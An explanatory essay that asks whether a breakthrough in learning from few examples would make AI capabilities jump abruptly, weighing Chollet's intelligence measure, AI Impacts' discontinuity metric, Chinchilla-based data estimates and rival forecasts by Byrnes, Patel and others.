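# Would a breakthrough in handling novel problems make AI capabilities jump?

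## What the claim is and how a jump is measured

Fluid abstraction is the ability to form a new concept or rule from a few examples and apply it to an unfamiliar kind of problem. Some researchers think that AI systems, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, mostly lack this ability, and that it is the only important thing they lack. They argue that a method that supplied it would let a machine learn almost any skill with little training, so AI capabilities would rise abruptly in many fields at once. Other researchers expect the ability to improve gradually from weak, partial versions, so that a chart of the results would continue its existing upward trend.

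It matters a good deal who is right. The research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, examined the question in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. The analysis links sudden jumps on the way to AGI with one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. The group found the arguments for such a jump unconvincing but left the question open.

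### Skill, and the ability to acquire it

In a small puzzle that illustrates the idea, the solver sees two worked examples, each a pair of grids with coloured cells. In the first example, the left-hand grid holds a two-by-two blue square and, some distance away, a red ring of eight cells around an empty one. The right-hand grid holds only the ring, with its middle cell now blue. In the second, the left-hand grid holds a green bar near a yellow ring, and the right-hand grid holds the yellow ring with a green middle. The solver must then draw the right-hand grid for a test whose left-hand grid holds an orange L-shape and a grey rectangular outline, one cell thick, around six empty cells. Most people would draw the grey outline with all six inner cells orange.

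They worked out a rule from two examples alone, something like "the loose piece is paint and the closed outline is a container", and applied it to shapes, colours and a hole size that neither example contains. A program with the rule "recolour the middle cell of a three-by-three ring" would fit both examples but fail the test. A program trained on a million paint-and-container puzzles would probably pass, but its success would be evidence of practice, and it might fail on the next kind of puzzle.

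The AI researcher François Chollet built a theory on that difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill at a task, he argued, is a poor sign of intelligence, because there are other ways to get it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks Chollet started, describes this as a purchase: with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, and the purchase hides how well the system generalises. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. His formula uses the mathematics of information, but its core is a fraction:

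intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill reached is performance at the end of learning. The difficulty of generalisation is the share of the solution that the training examples leave open; it is zero if the simplest program that handles the training cases also handles the test. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contained before it started, and experience is the relevant information that it took in along the way. (The full version also weights tasks by their value and averages over different courses of training.)

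Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two systems reach a skill of 0.9 on the same task, which has a difficulty of 0.5, and that both have priors of 0.2. The first needed 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.45 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5. The second needed 2.8, so it scores 0.45 ÷ 3 = 0.15. The first learns ten times as efficiently as the second, although their final performance is the same. The more familiar term "sample efficiency" means how little data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Chollet's measure is stricter because it also counts what the designers built in and gives no credit for tests that merely repeat the training.

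Nobody can compute the formula exactly for a real system, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that length. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. It consists of three benchmarks, two made of grid puzzles and one of interactive games, all meant to be new to the solver and easy for people. The puzzles draw on a few basic concepts, such as objects and counting, so a high score should reflect learning on the spot more than stored knowledge.

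### Five steps to a jump

Nothing so far implies that anything will happen suddenly. Systems might get better at such puzzles year by year, as they have got better at much else. The prediction of an abrupt rise needs a longer argument:

1. One ingredient, fluid abstraction, is missing from present AI, and its absence explains most of the weakness on new problems.
2. The ingredient makes learning cheap for nearly any skill.
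3. Unused resources magnify the gain.
4. The first working version is already strong.
5. AI research done by AI adds to the gain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly a system resists being made smarter. He imagines that human-level AI is delayed because "one key insight long eludes programmers". When the insight arrives, the AI "might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". Bostrom presents this as possible in some situations, not as a forecast, and doesn't specify in this passage what the insight would be.

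A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the chapter, grants that a last insight could arrive when everything else is ready, but objects that this seems to happen rarely on a large scale and that one could tell the same story about any project. The objection seems right if we consider only the passage itself. Anyone defending the leap has to explain what is special about intelligence, and one attempt is the idea that a single ingredient makes all other learning easy.

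Three of the five steps are essential for a jump. First, weakness on new problems must come from the lack of a single ingredient. If it has a dozen causes, researchers will remove them one at a time and capabilities will improve gradually. Second, the ingredient must make other kinds of learning more efficient, or the gain will be limited to the puzzles. Third, the first version must be strong. If it is weak and its successors improve at an ordinary pace, there will be several years of middling systems and no jump. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has described a scenario in which the successors improve faster.

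Unused resources and AI-driven research only enlarge a jump that has some other cause. Such resources are usually called an "overhang", which covers chips, recorded knowledge and anything else already in place that a new method could use at once. Bostrom mentions enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies, and a system that reads through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. But AI Impacts points out that any new program can be copied onto millions of machines, and this rarely produces a leap. A new audio player, for example, spreads everywhere but replaces one that was only slightly worse.

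The discussion under *Superintelligence 6* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If cheap chips and readable text went unused through all the years in which AI was climbing towards human level, perhaps lesser systems could not use them at all. In that case, the sudden change in what systems can use needs explaining, and the overhang does not explain it. However, a large overhang could make the weak stage so short that few people would see it, because a method that is weak on a single machine might be strong on ten thousand machines a month later.

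When AI does AI research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. AI Impacts does not count this feedback loop as a discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. But it concedes that a loop that sped up enough would feel much like a discontinuity to anyone living through it.

### Years of progress in one step

Observers may disagree about whether a rise in capabilities is a jump, but AI Impacts offers a way to measure one. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from the earlier trend. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the earlier rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. In the group's example, the playing strength of chess programs shows a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress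 investigation* uses much higher thresholds, calling a discontinuity "moderate" if it brings 10 to 100 years of progress at once and "large" if it brings at least 100.

Suppose an index measures how well machines diagnose faulty engines. Over ten years the best score rises from 20 to 60, or 4 points a year, so the expected score for year 11 is 64. Instead, a new system scores 104 that year. At the old rate, the index would have reached 104 in year 21, so the score came ten years early, which is just enough to count as a moderate discontinuity.

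Suppose instead that the same 40 points had come unevenly, with 2 a year in the first five years and 6 a year in the last five. Extending the recent rate gives an expected score of 66 in year 11. The new score is 38 points above that, which is a little over six years of progress at 6 points a year, so it no longer counts as a moderate discontinuity. The new system is as good as before, but it is being compared with a different trend, and AI Impacts says it chooses the trend by judgement.

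This measure also requires a larger advance when a field is improving faster. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a ten-year jump is a doubling, but if it doubles every year, a ten-year jump is an increase of about a thousandfold. An advance in a fast-moving field can therefore be enormous in absolute terms and still equal only a year or two of progress.

Brand-new measures cause a different problem. A company that has never built a scooter has always had a count of zero, so its first scooter counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every count that starts at zero has a jump like this. A sudden first success on a test that every earlier system failed completely may mislead for the same reason, so measures with a long record of partial success are more informative.

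Two such measures exist for AI in general. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks and track progress after any one benchmark becomes too easy.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The measure is most closely associated with the evaluation group METR.

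### Bends, and fast growth without a step

A bend in the trend is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a single large step. The engine index stood at 60 in year 10. If its rate then rises from 4 points a year to 12, the next four scores are 72, 84, 96 and 108. By year 14 the machines are eight years ahead of the old schedule, but no single year brought more than three years' worth of old progress. How often people measure matters almost as much as what they measure, because someone who tested the machines only in years 10 and 14 would see one leap of 48 points and might well report a discontinuity.

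Bostrom describes how a bend could occur even if the underlying work proceeds steadily. A system might have two parts, a collection of special-purpose techniques and a general reasoner, and always use the better of their two answers. If the special techniques stay at a score of 50 while the reasoner starts at 10 and gains 10 points a year, the overall score stays flat for four years and then climbs by 10 points a year. An outsider would see a sudden change, but anyone who had tested the reasoner separately would have expected it.

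Growth can also become extremely fast with neither a step nor a bend. A quantity that doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one grows sixteenfold in fifteen years, mostly near the end, but follows the same pattern throughout. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay written to separate "fast" from "discontinuous", uses the history of world output as its example. Over ten thousand years, output roughly follows such a curve, although the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay defines discontinuity more broadly than AI Impacts does, including sudden changes in the rate of progress, so a sharp enough bend would qualify.

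The distinction matters for the word "takeoff", which means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration: slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based instead on economic growth during the run-up. As AI Impacts quotes his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

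"Slow" is relative here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, a more usual rate for the world economy, doubling takes over twenty years. The test shows whether a period of merely very powerful AI comes before the period of overwhelmingly powerful AI. A takeoff could pass it and still be over within a few years, which would make it moderate by Bostrom's durations.

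### Capability and economic effect

Christiano's test measures output, and output can jump when capability has not. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In a version with invented numbers, the ordinary part starts at 100 and grows 3% a year, while the AI part starts at 0.01 and grows smoothly, tenfold every year. Total output rises by about 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 11% in the third and 78% in the fourth, and in the fifth it multiplies by more than five. This takeoff fails the test for slowness because the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. Yet the AI part never departed from its trend, and was just too small to notice until it was nearly as big as the rest of the economy.

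It is at least as plausible that AI capabilities would jump and economic output would not. If a system became able to do a job within a week, output might still take a decade to rise, because firms would have to install the system, connect it to their records, satisfy regulators and learn when to trust it, while factories and laboratory experiments went on at their own speed. AI Impacts argues that an important new ability would show up suddenly in some broad measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That may hold for the first firm to use the system. But delays in adoption could make the rise in world output gradual, and an economist looking at annual figures could not tell whether the AI itself had improved suddenly or gradually.

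## Whether one missing ingredient explains the weakness on novel problems

The human brain is the main reason to think that a single ingredient could matter so much. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" and that large language models lack it. He points to the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which is made of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers of neurons each. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else from experience. For anyone who doubts that, he makes a similar argument about the brain as a whole. Its design has to fit into a rather small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet that one design, unmodified, produced farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much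 to do with survival on the African savannah.

People didn't need a new part of the brain for each of those inventions, so the inventions give no reason to think AI needs a new method for every field. Someone who wants to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot just practises for a few hours. Byrnes expects the right learning algorithm to learn new tasks the same way, so no human or AI would have to do separate research for each new use.

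Byrnes makes a strong case that a general learner is possible and that its design is compact. He gives less evidence that the design has only one essential part, or that language models lack only one. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Even if only 1% of them described how the brain learns, those 30 million letters could specify many separate mechanisms. Today's AI systems might already have some of these and lack others.

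No one has found the algorithm either. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen rejects the idea that biological neurons have some near-perfect design. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but these at best match backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new component. Byrnes responds to such doubts by arguing that some simple things are very hard to find. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, though its proof may be short.

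### The difference in data

*The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, estimates how much worse machines are than people at learning. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. If anything, that figure is too high, because it assumes 2,000 words in every waking hour for 18 years. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 10 trillion tokens, a model gets 50,000 times as much text as a person, and at 200 trillion, a million times as much.

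Driving is another example. A teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving systems.

These figures describe sample efficiency during training, which is different from fluid abstraction. A language model that needed trillions of words to learn English can often pick up an invented notation from one example in its prompt. Inferring a single missing ingredient from the data gap requires assuming that the same defect makes models need so much training data and struggle with new problems.

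Patel's best support for that assumption comes from what happens after the main stage of training. He says that a model already trained on trillions of words still needs hundreds of human experts to produce examples of each professional skill. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated adult learning a new programming language doesn't need anything like this. But Patel infers the model's need from job advertisements and the revenue of companies that sell such examples, not from a controlled comparison. A developer may buy a thousand examples because they are worth the price, even if a model could have learned something from fifty.

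### Whether larger models would close the gap

If models only had to grow, they would need no new ingredient. Larger models learn more from each word, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. If a synapse is worth about one parameter, making models twenty times larger might be enough.

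He rejects this on the basis of a formula from the "Chinchilla" study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models of different sizes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the error due to limited model size, and the term with D is the error due to limited data.

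Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The larger size cuts the size error by about α per cent, and the smaller amount of data raises the data error by about β per cent. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size error is then β/α times the data error, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model become infinitely large. The size error disappears, and the developer can reduce the data from D to a smaller amount D′, at which the data error alone equals the old total:

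B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is about 8.5 times, which Patel rounds to 10. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in those constants and re-estimated them as α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which gives a saving of about 7.1 times. The original study's best-known model, also called Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 190 billion tokens, still nearly a thousand times what a person hears and reads while growing up.

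The calculation assumes that the developer split the budget in the best way. Many developers instead train small models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a possible saving of about 166 times, since most of that data made up for the model's small size. Patel's limit fits the largest models better, because a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would have 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as Chinchilla.

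It also assumes that a formula fitted to ordinary models holds for infinitely large ones, that the training method stays the same, and that equal loss means equal ability. The last assumption looks doubtful. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, probably predicts the next token better than people do. If so, people could never match a modern model's loss, however much they read, and their advantage must lie in something loss measures poorly.

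Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested what happens when the data stays fixed and the model grows. They used 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a childhood. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, probably because it fitted quirks of its training text that did not carry over to new text. The steady improvement in the formula appeared only once they raised the weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They extrapolated that an infinite number of infinitely large models would reach a loss for which the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data. For a group of five models that they actually trained, the figure was 3.75 times.

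Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a tenfold saving in data after a few weeks of work. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. That saving is already larger than the factor of 8.5, although the starting points differ, so the limit derived from Chinchilla applies to one way of training, not to neural networks in general.

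A factor of ten is still small compared with 50,000, and these experiments used little data and small models. Kim and colleagues also found that their methods made each token worth several tokens but hardly changed the rate at which more data reduces the loss. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", and he seems right that size alone won't put today's models on it. However, five separate tenfold improvements would multiply to 100,000. If such improvements exist and don't overlap, the gap could close without any single breakthrough.

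A long record of sample efficiency would show whether this is already happening, but the existing long records measure computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), another essay by Byrnes, collects three estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance falls. In all three, it halves about every six to eight months. But a method that reduces the computing needed doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed, and Kim and colleagues reduced the data needed by using more computing on each token.

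Even the record for computing is hard to interpret. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for less than a hundredfold gain in small models and attributes most of the rest to methods whose advantage grows with scale.

There are only scattered measurements for data. Like Kim and colleagues, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a study of training on long artificial documents, measures how much more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The figures of 5.17 in September 2025 and 10 in March 2026 don't establish a trend, because the two teams used different amounts of data and different baselines. Patel himself doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much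 in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly found more and better data.

### One gap or several

Some researchers reply that the comparison between people and machines is unfair in several ways, and that correcting for these removes most of the gap. They usually point first to prior knowledge. A teenager learning to drive already knows what roads, pedestrians and brakes are, whereas a new neural network starts with no prior knowledge.

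Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much people depend on such knowledge by disguising a simple platform game in different ways. They drew meaningful objects as plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use, and turned the game on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. When they masked the main visual cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. It did about as well after most of the changes as before, because it had never used those cues.

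The slowdown was at least tenfold, and it understates the value of prior knowledge, because the players still had their eyesight, sense of space and expectations about physics. Patel argues that the players' prior knowledge can't all have come from evolution, because the genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could have supplied some compact biases that steer a child's learning in useful directions, but people must have learned the rest efficiently from experience after birth.

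Children may get more data than the word count implies, because they also see, hear and touch the world. The eyes alone send the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the first 12 years, this adds up to roughly 15 times the information in the text used to train a leading model.

Gwern objects that most of the sensory stream is repetitive. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet he notes that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. If abundant sensory data explained human learning, losing most of it would greatly damage general intelligence, and it doesn't. Sensory experience probably helps give words their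 meaning, but it can't account for much of the gap.

Size explains more in the case of driving. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters in compressed form. The brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A model that small has to make up for its size with data, like the model with 8 billion parameters in the calculation above.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's hours behind the wheel with all of Waymo's data. He proposes a fairer test, in which an AI system spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known general learning algorithm would learn to drive competently this way. If such an algorithm existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did.

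A sceptic replied that there was perhaps a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though the resulting model might be too large to fit in a car. Two years is much more than 30 hours, so the sceptic seems to concede a good part of Byrnes's point. The sceptic also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

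The existing method relies on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A system with a world model can practise in the simulator, so it needs less real experience. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) built such a system, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game. It clearly outperformed earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

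But imagined games still count as practice. The chess and Go program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that if a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. He thinks people can't rehearse on that scale because someone replaying a game in their head pays little attention to the world, which leaves less time for gaining new experience.

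Prior knowledge and size clearly explain part of the gap, and world models are one way to reduce it. But nobody has measured how much each contributes, and the unexplained part could still be a factor of a hundred or more.

### The candidates

People who believe in a missing ingredient disagree about what it is. One candidate is program search. The system writes possible rules as short programs, discards those that fail on the examples, and prefers the shortest of the rest. In the puzzle with the loose piece of paint and the closed outline, it would look for the shortest program that produces both right-hand grids. Gwern describes intelligence in general as a search over programs with enough computing power. But with 50 basic operations there are nearly 10^17 programs of ten steps, so a practical system has to learn from some source which programs are worth trying.

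Another candidate is continual learning, which means lasting learning that continues after deployment. The essay *Continual Learning* calls it the missing piece of AGI and distinguishes it from memory. A household robot with a good memory could look up which plants it watered last week, while one that learned continually would also get better at looking after plants. Most language models neither remember nor learn continually by themselves, because their parameters stay fixed after training and they lose whatever no longer fits in the prompt.

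Byrnes favours something close to world models. He thinks the brain uses an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and plans with a model of the world. Others favour better value signals, which are internal signs of whether things are going well. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that evolution's most important discovery was the set of goals on which the brain trains itself. Curiosity is one such goal. Agent57, a game-playing system rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a well-known set, including some where earlier systems had failed because points were so rare. Byrnes doubts that rewards account for most of the gap.

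Gwern proposes training an extremely large network on a small, varied set of data, with large adjustments at each step and strong penalties on the parameters. He expects the network to perform badly for most of its training and then settle on solutions that generalise as human ones do. He calls the idea speculative. The gains that Kim and colleagues got from heavier weight decay lend it some support, but they came gradually as the models grew.

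These candidates are different abilities, and a baker learning to use an unfamiliar oven needs all four. After burning three loaves, she works out that the back left corner runs hot, which is a new rule learned from a few examples. She can predict what will happen if she turns the tray halfway through, and she can smell that a batch is going wrong before it is ruined. The next morning she still remembers all this. A system that lacked any one of these abilities would be a poor baker even if it had the other three.

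One algorithm may still provide all four abilities, as Byrnes believes the brain's does. If so, progress on one should bring progress on the others. But the AI system EfficientZero V2 learned a good world model to plan with and still lacked a good sense of what to try. Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It beat the human score on 15, sometimes by a wide margin, but scored about 100 in the detective game Private Eye, where the human score is about 70,000. The games it lost mostly required patient exploration with few rewards along the way.

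Lee and colleagues (2026) found evidence more favourable to a common core. Before training a language model on text, they trained it on patterns of coloured cells, each of which followed its own hidden rule. The model could predict the next cells only by working out the rule. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model without this preparation. Preparing a model on web text instead helped less, even with ten times as much data. One would expect these results if finding rules were a general ability that also helps with learning language. The gain was modest, though, and the researchers got it by adding a stage to an ordinary training method.

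On this evidence, the weakness on novel problems probably has several overlapping causes. Some remedies already partly exist, such as world models that work in games. That makes gradual progress more likely than a jump, unless the remedies are of little use until someone combines them.

### A sudden arrival or a distant one

The same gap in learning has led people to very different forecasts. Byrnes concludes that a much better algorithm exists but has not been found. He guesses, without much confidence, that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. He expects the algorithm, once found, to run on very little hardware and need little further work, so its arrival would be sudden.

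Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at similar facts and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II but, by Bouchard's estimate, needed over 2,500 times as much practice as a professional player. Bouchard thinks AGI must be far off because general intelligence requires fast learning and nobody knows how to make machines learn fast. Bouchard also sees no reason to expect the missing knowledge to come suddenly.

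Byrnes has said he finds the two positions quite compatible, and he is right on the main point. An algorithm that nobody understands could be decades away and still transform the field within months of its discovery. The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine when the algorithm will be found or how quickly it will change the field. Bouchard's near-certainty about 2032 also depends on assuming that an algorithm nobody understands today will take a long time to find, but the fact that a problem is unsolved doesn't show how long it will take to solve.

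*Continual Learning* concludes, more cautiously, that nobody can forecast AGI at all. Forecasters can extend a clear curve of rising performance, but the essay puts progress on long-term memory at zero, so there is no curve to extend. That may be true of memory, but it is less true of sample efficiency, where researchers have already recorded fivefold and tenfold gains, though not yet for long enough to establish a trend.

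## How cheaper learning would raise capability

A method that learns from far fewer examples would make capability jump only if it brought many skills within reach at nearly the same time. That depends on what it takes to teach a model a skill now and on why developers haven't already taught models the rest.

### What a new skill costs today

Developers usually add a professional skill to a language model in two stages. First, experts write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up grading rubrics. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

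The experts are necessary because practice works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts, 300 attempts will give it about three successes to learn from. If it solves the task once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts have about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. Expert examples raise the initial success rate enough for practice to work.

Long tasks make this training even less efficient. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, explained why to Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025. In the simplest form of this training, the model gets a score only when it finishes, perhaps after thousands of steps, and learns nothing before then. Better value signals could show much earlier that an approach was failing, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows before the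 game ends that something went wrong. Sutskever expects such signals to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them.

Sutskever is more worried about how little the practice carries over to other work. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expect a better career for a student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. If models resemble the first student, developers have to pay for more training for each related skill. Sutskever has heard that all the AI companies have teams whose only job is to produce new practice environments.

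### One design for every job

Byrnes expects most of this work to disappear, because the right algorithm would learn each new job by itself. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he contrasts his view with two others. People who see AI as an ordinary technology expect humans to do the research and development for each new use, such as a particular kind of industrial design, while people who expect language models to become AGI think AI systems will do it.

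Byrnes sees AGI mainly as the ability to find things out, so a very advanced system might start out without any knowledge of whole subjects. He imagines a million fast, enlarged copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who have never come across cryptocurrency. After a day of reading and trying out the code, which would feel like months or years at their speed, they would know more about it than any human expert.

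A reader replied under the post that this might not differ much from what the language-model camp expects. The reader argued that if AI systems can build the training data and practice environments for any skill, they can produce a system with that skill, and how it learned hardly matters as long as the process is quick and cheap. The reader added that people also have to work out how to learn things, and that they go to school.

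Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. He would expect someone in the language-model camp to propose collecting a huge set of emails and files from successful restaurant owners and training the AI on them, or building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners don't learn the trade that way. Such projects are often slow or expensive, and may be impossible if the records don't exist. Byrnes conceded that if they were always as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning, the difference between the two ways of learning wouldn't matter much for the speed of takeoff.

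The reader accepted there was a real difference but didn't expect it to change the overall outcome much. An AGI could probably learn to run a restaurant without a simulator. For harder tasks, people too would benefit from building training material, especially if one person's learning could serve a million others.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about missing records. If nobody has recorded what the customers in one town order, a simulator can't teach it to an AI, which would have to learn it from a few weeks of trading. Automated training could still spread through the many jobs for which records exist. But engineers can automate it in pieces, with one tool that writes practice tasks, another that grades the attempts and a third that finds gaps in the data. The effort needed to train each skill would then fall in stages, whereas Byrnes's learner would remove most of it at once.

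### When a saving becomes a jump

To illustrate how much the cost of learning matters, suppose that useful skills cost between $1,000 and $1 billion each to learn, and that each of the six tenfold ranges in between contains the same number of skills. These numbers are invented. If a developer acquires every skill that costs less than $1 million, its coverage, meaning the share of useful skills it has acquired, is 50%, because three of the six ranges fall below $1 million.

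If all learning becomes ten times cheaper, the developer can afford skills that used to cost up to ten times its budget, and coverage rises to four sixths, or 67%. A thousandfold saving raises it to 100%. If every skill instead costs between $1 million and $10 million, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the developer can't afford any of them at first, but a tenfold saving makes them all affordable.

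| Learning becomes cheaper by a factor of | Coverage if costs run from $1,000 to $1 billion | Coverage if costs run from $1 million to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 100% |
| 100 | 83% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The cost of learning may also fall gradually. If it halves every year, coverage in the wide range grows by about 5 percentage points a year and takes ten years to reach 100%. In the narrow range, coverage grows by about 30 points a year and goes from 0% to 100% in a little over three years. That would be very fast, but the change would still be spread over several years.

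How abrupt the rise is therefore depends on how tightly the costs cluster and how fast the saving comes. If costs had been halving every year, a sudden thousandfold saving would equal ten years of progress, just enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. At the same rate, a sudden tenfold saving would equal a little over three years of progress in cost, even if it raised coverage from 0 to 100%. A bigger budget has the same effect as cheaper learning, so growth in spending would already be raising coverage before any breakthrough.

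Skills seem to vary widely in how much human teaching they need, which suggests that capability would rise gradually as models learn more efficiently. Hundreds of experts may be enough to teach a model to format documents, whereas *The data black hole at the center of AI* reports that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks. But models may lack some skills for the same reason. A bookkeeper learns which suppliers always invoice late, and a nurse learns which patients play down their pain. If models can't do either of these things because they don't keep learning at work, one improvement could make both possible.

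Byrnes's learner would also make some skills cheaper by a larger factor than others, because developers would pay for its study instead of for experts and practice environments. A skill that used to need a billion-dollar dataset might then cost little more than one that needed a few examples. Still, some skills can take people about a thousand times as long to learn as others. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a surgeon may train for ten years, or roughly 20,000 hours. So if the first such learner were expensive to run, it would probably master the easy skills well before the hard ones.

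### Skills that pay only above a certain level

In the model, a system either has a skill or lacks it, but most skills improve by degrees. Gradual improvement can still have sudden effects if a skill is useless below some level and valuable above it. AI Impacts calls this a payoff threshold and gives the example of boats. Someone who wants to reach the next island gains nothing from years of improvements to boats until one can make the crossing.

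AI Impacts doubts that thresholds cause many jumps in value, because people can see the reward coming and will spend money to reach it. Suppose that guns can fire bullets at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much on a gun that fast. Bullet speed might leap, but the price would rise too, so there would be no great leap in value for money. AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also assumes that money can buy the improvement. If developers lack an idea, they may be unable to get the benefit early at any price, and value could still jump when someone has the idea.

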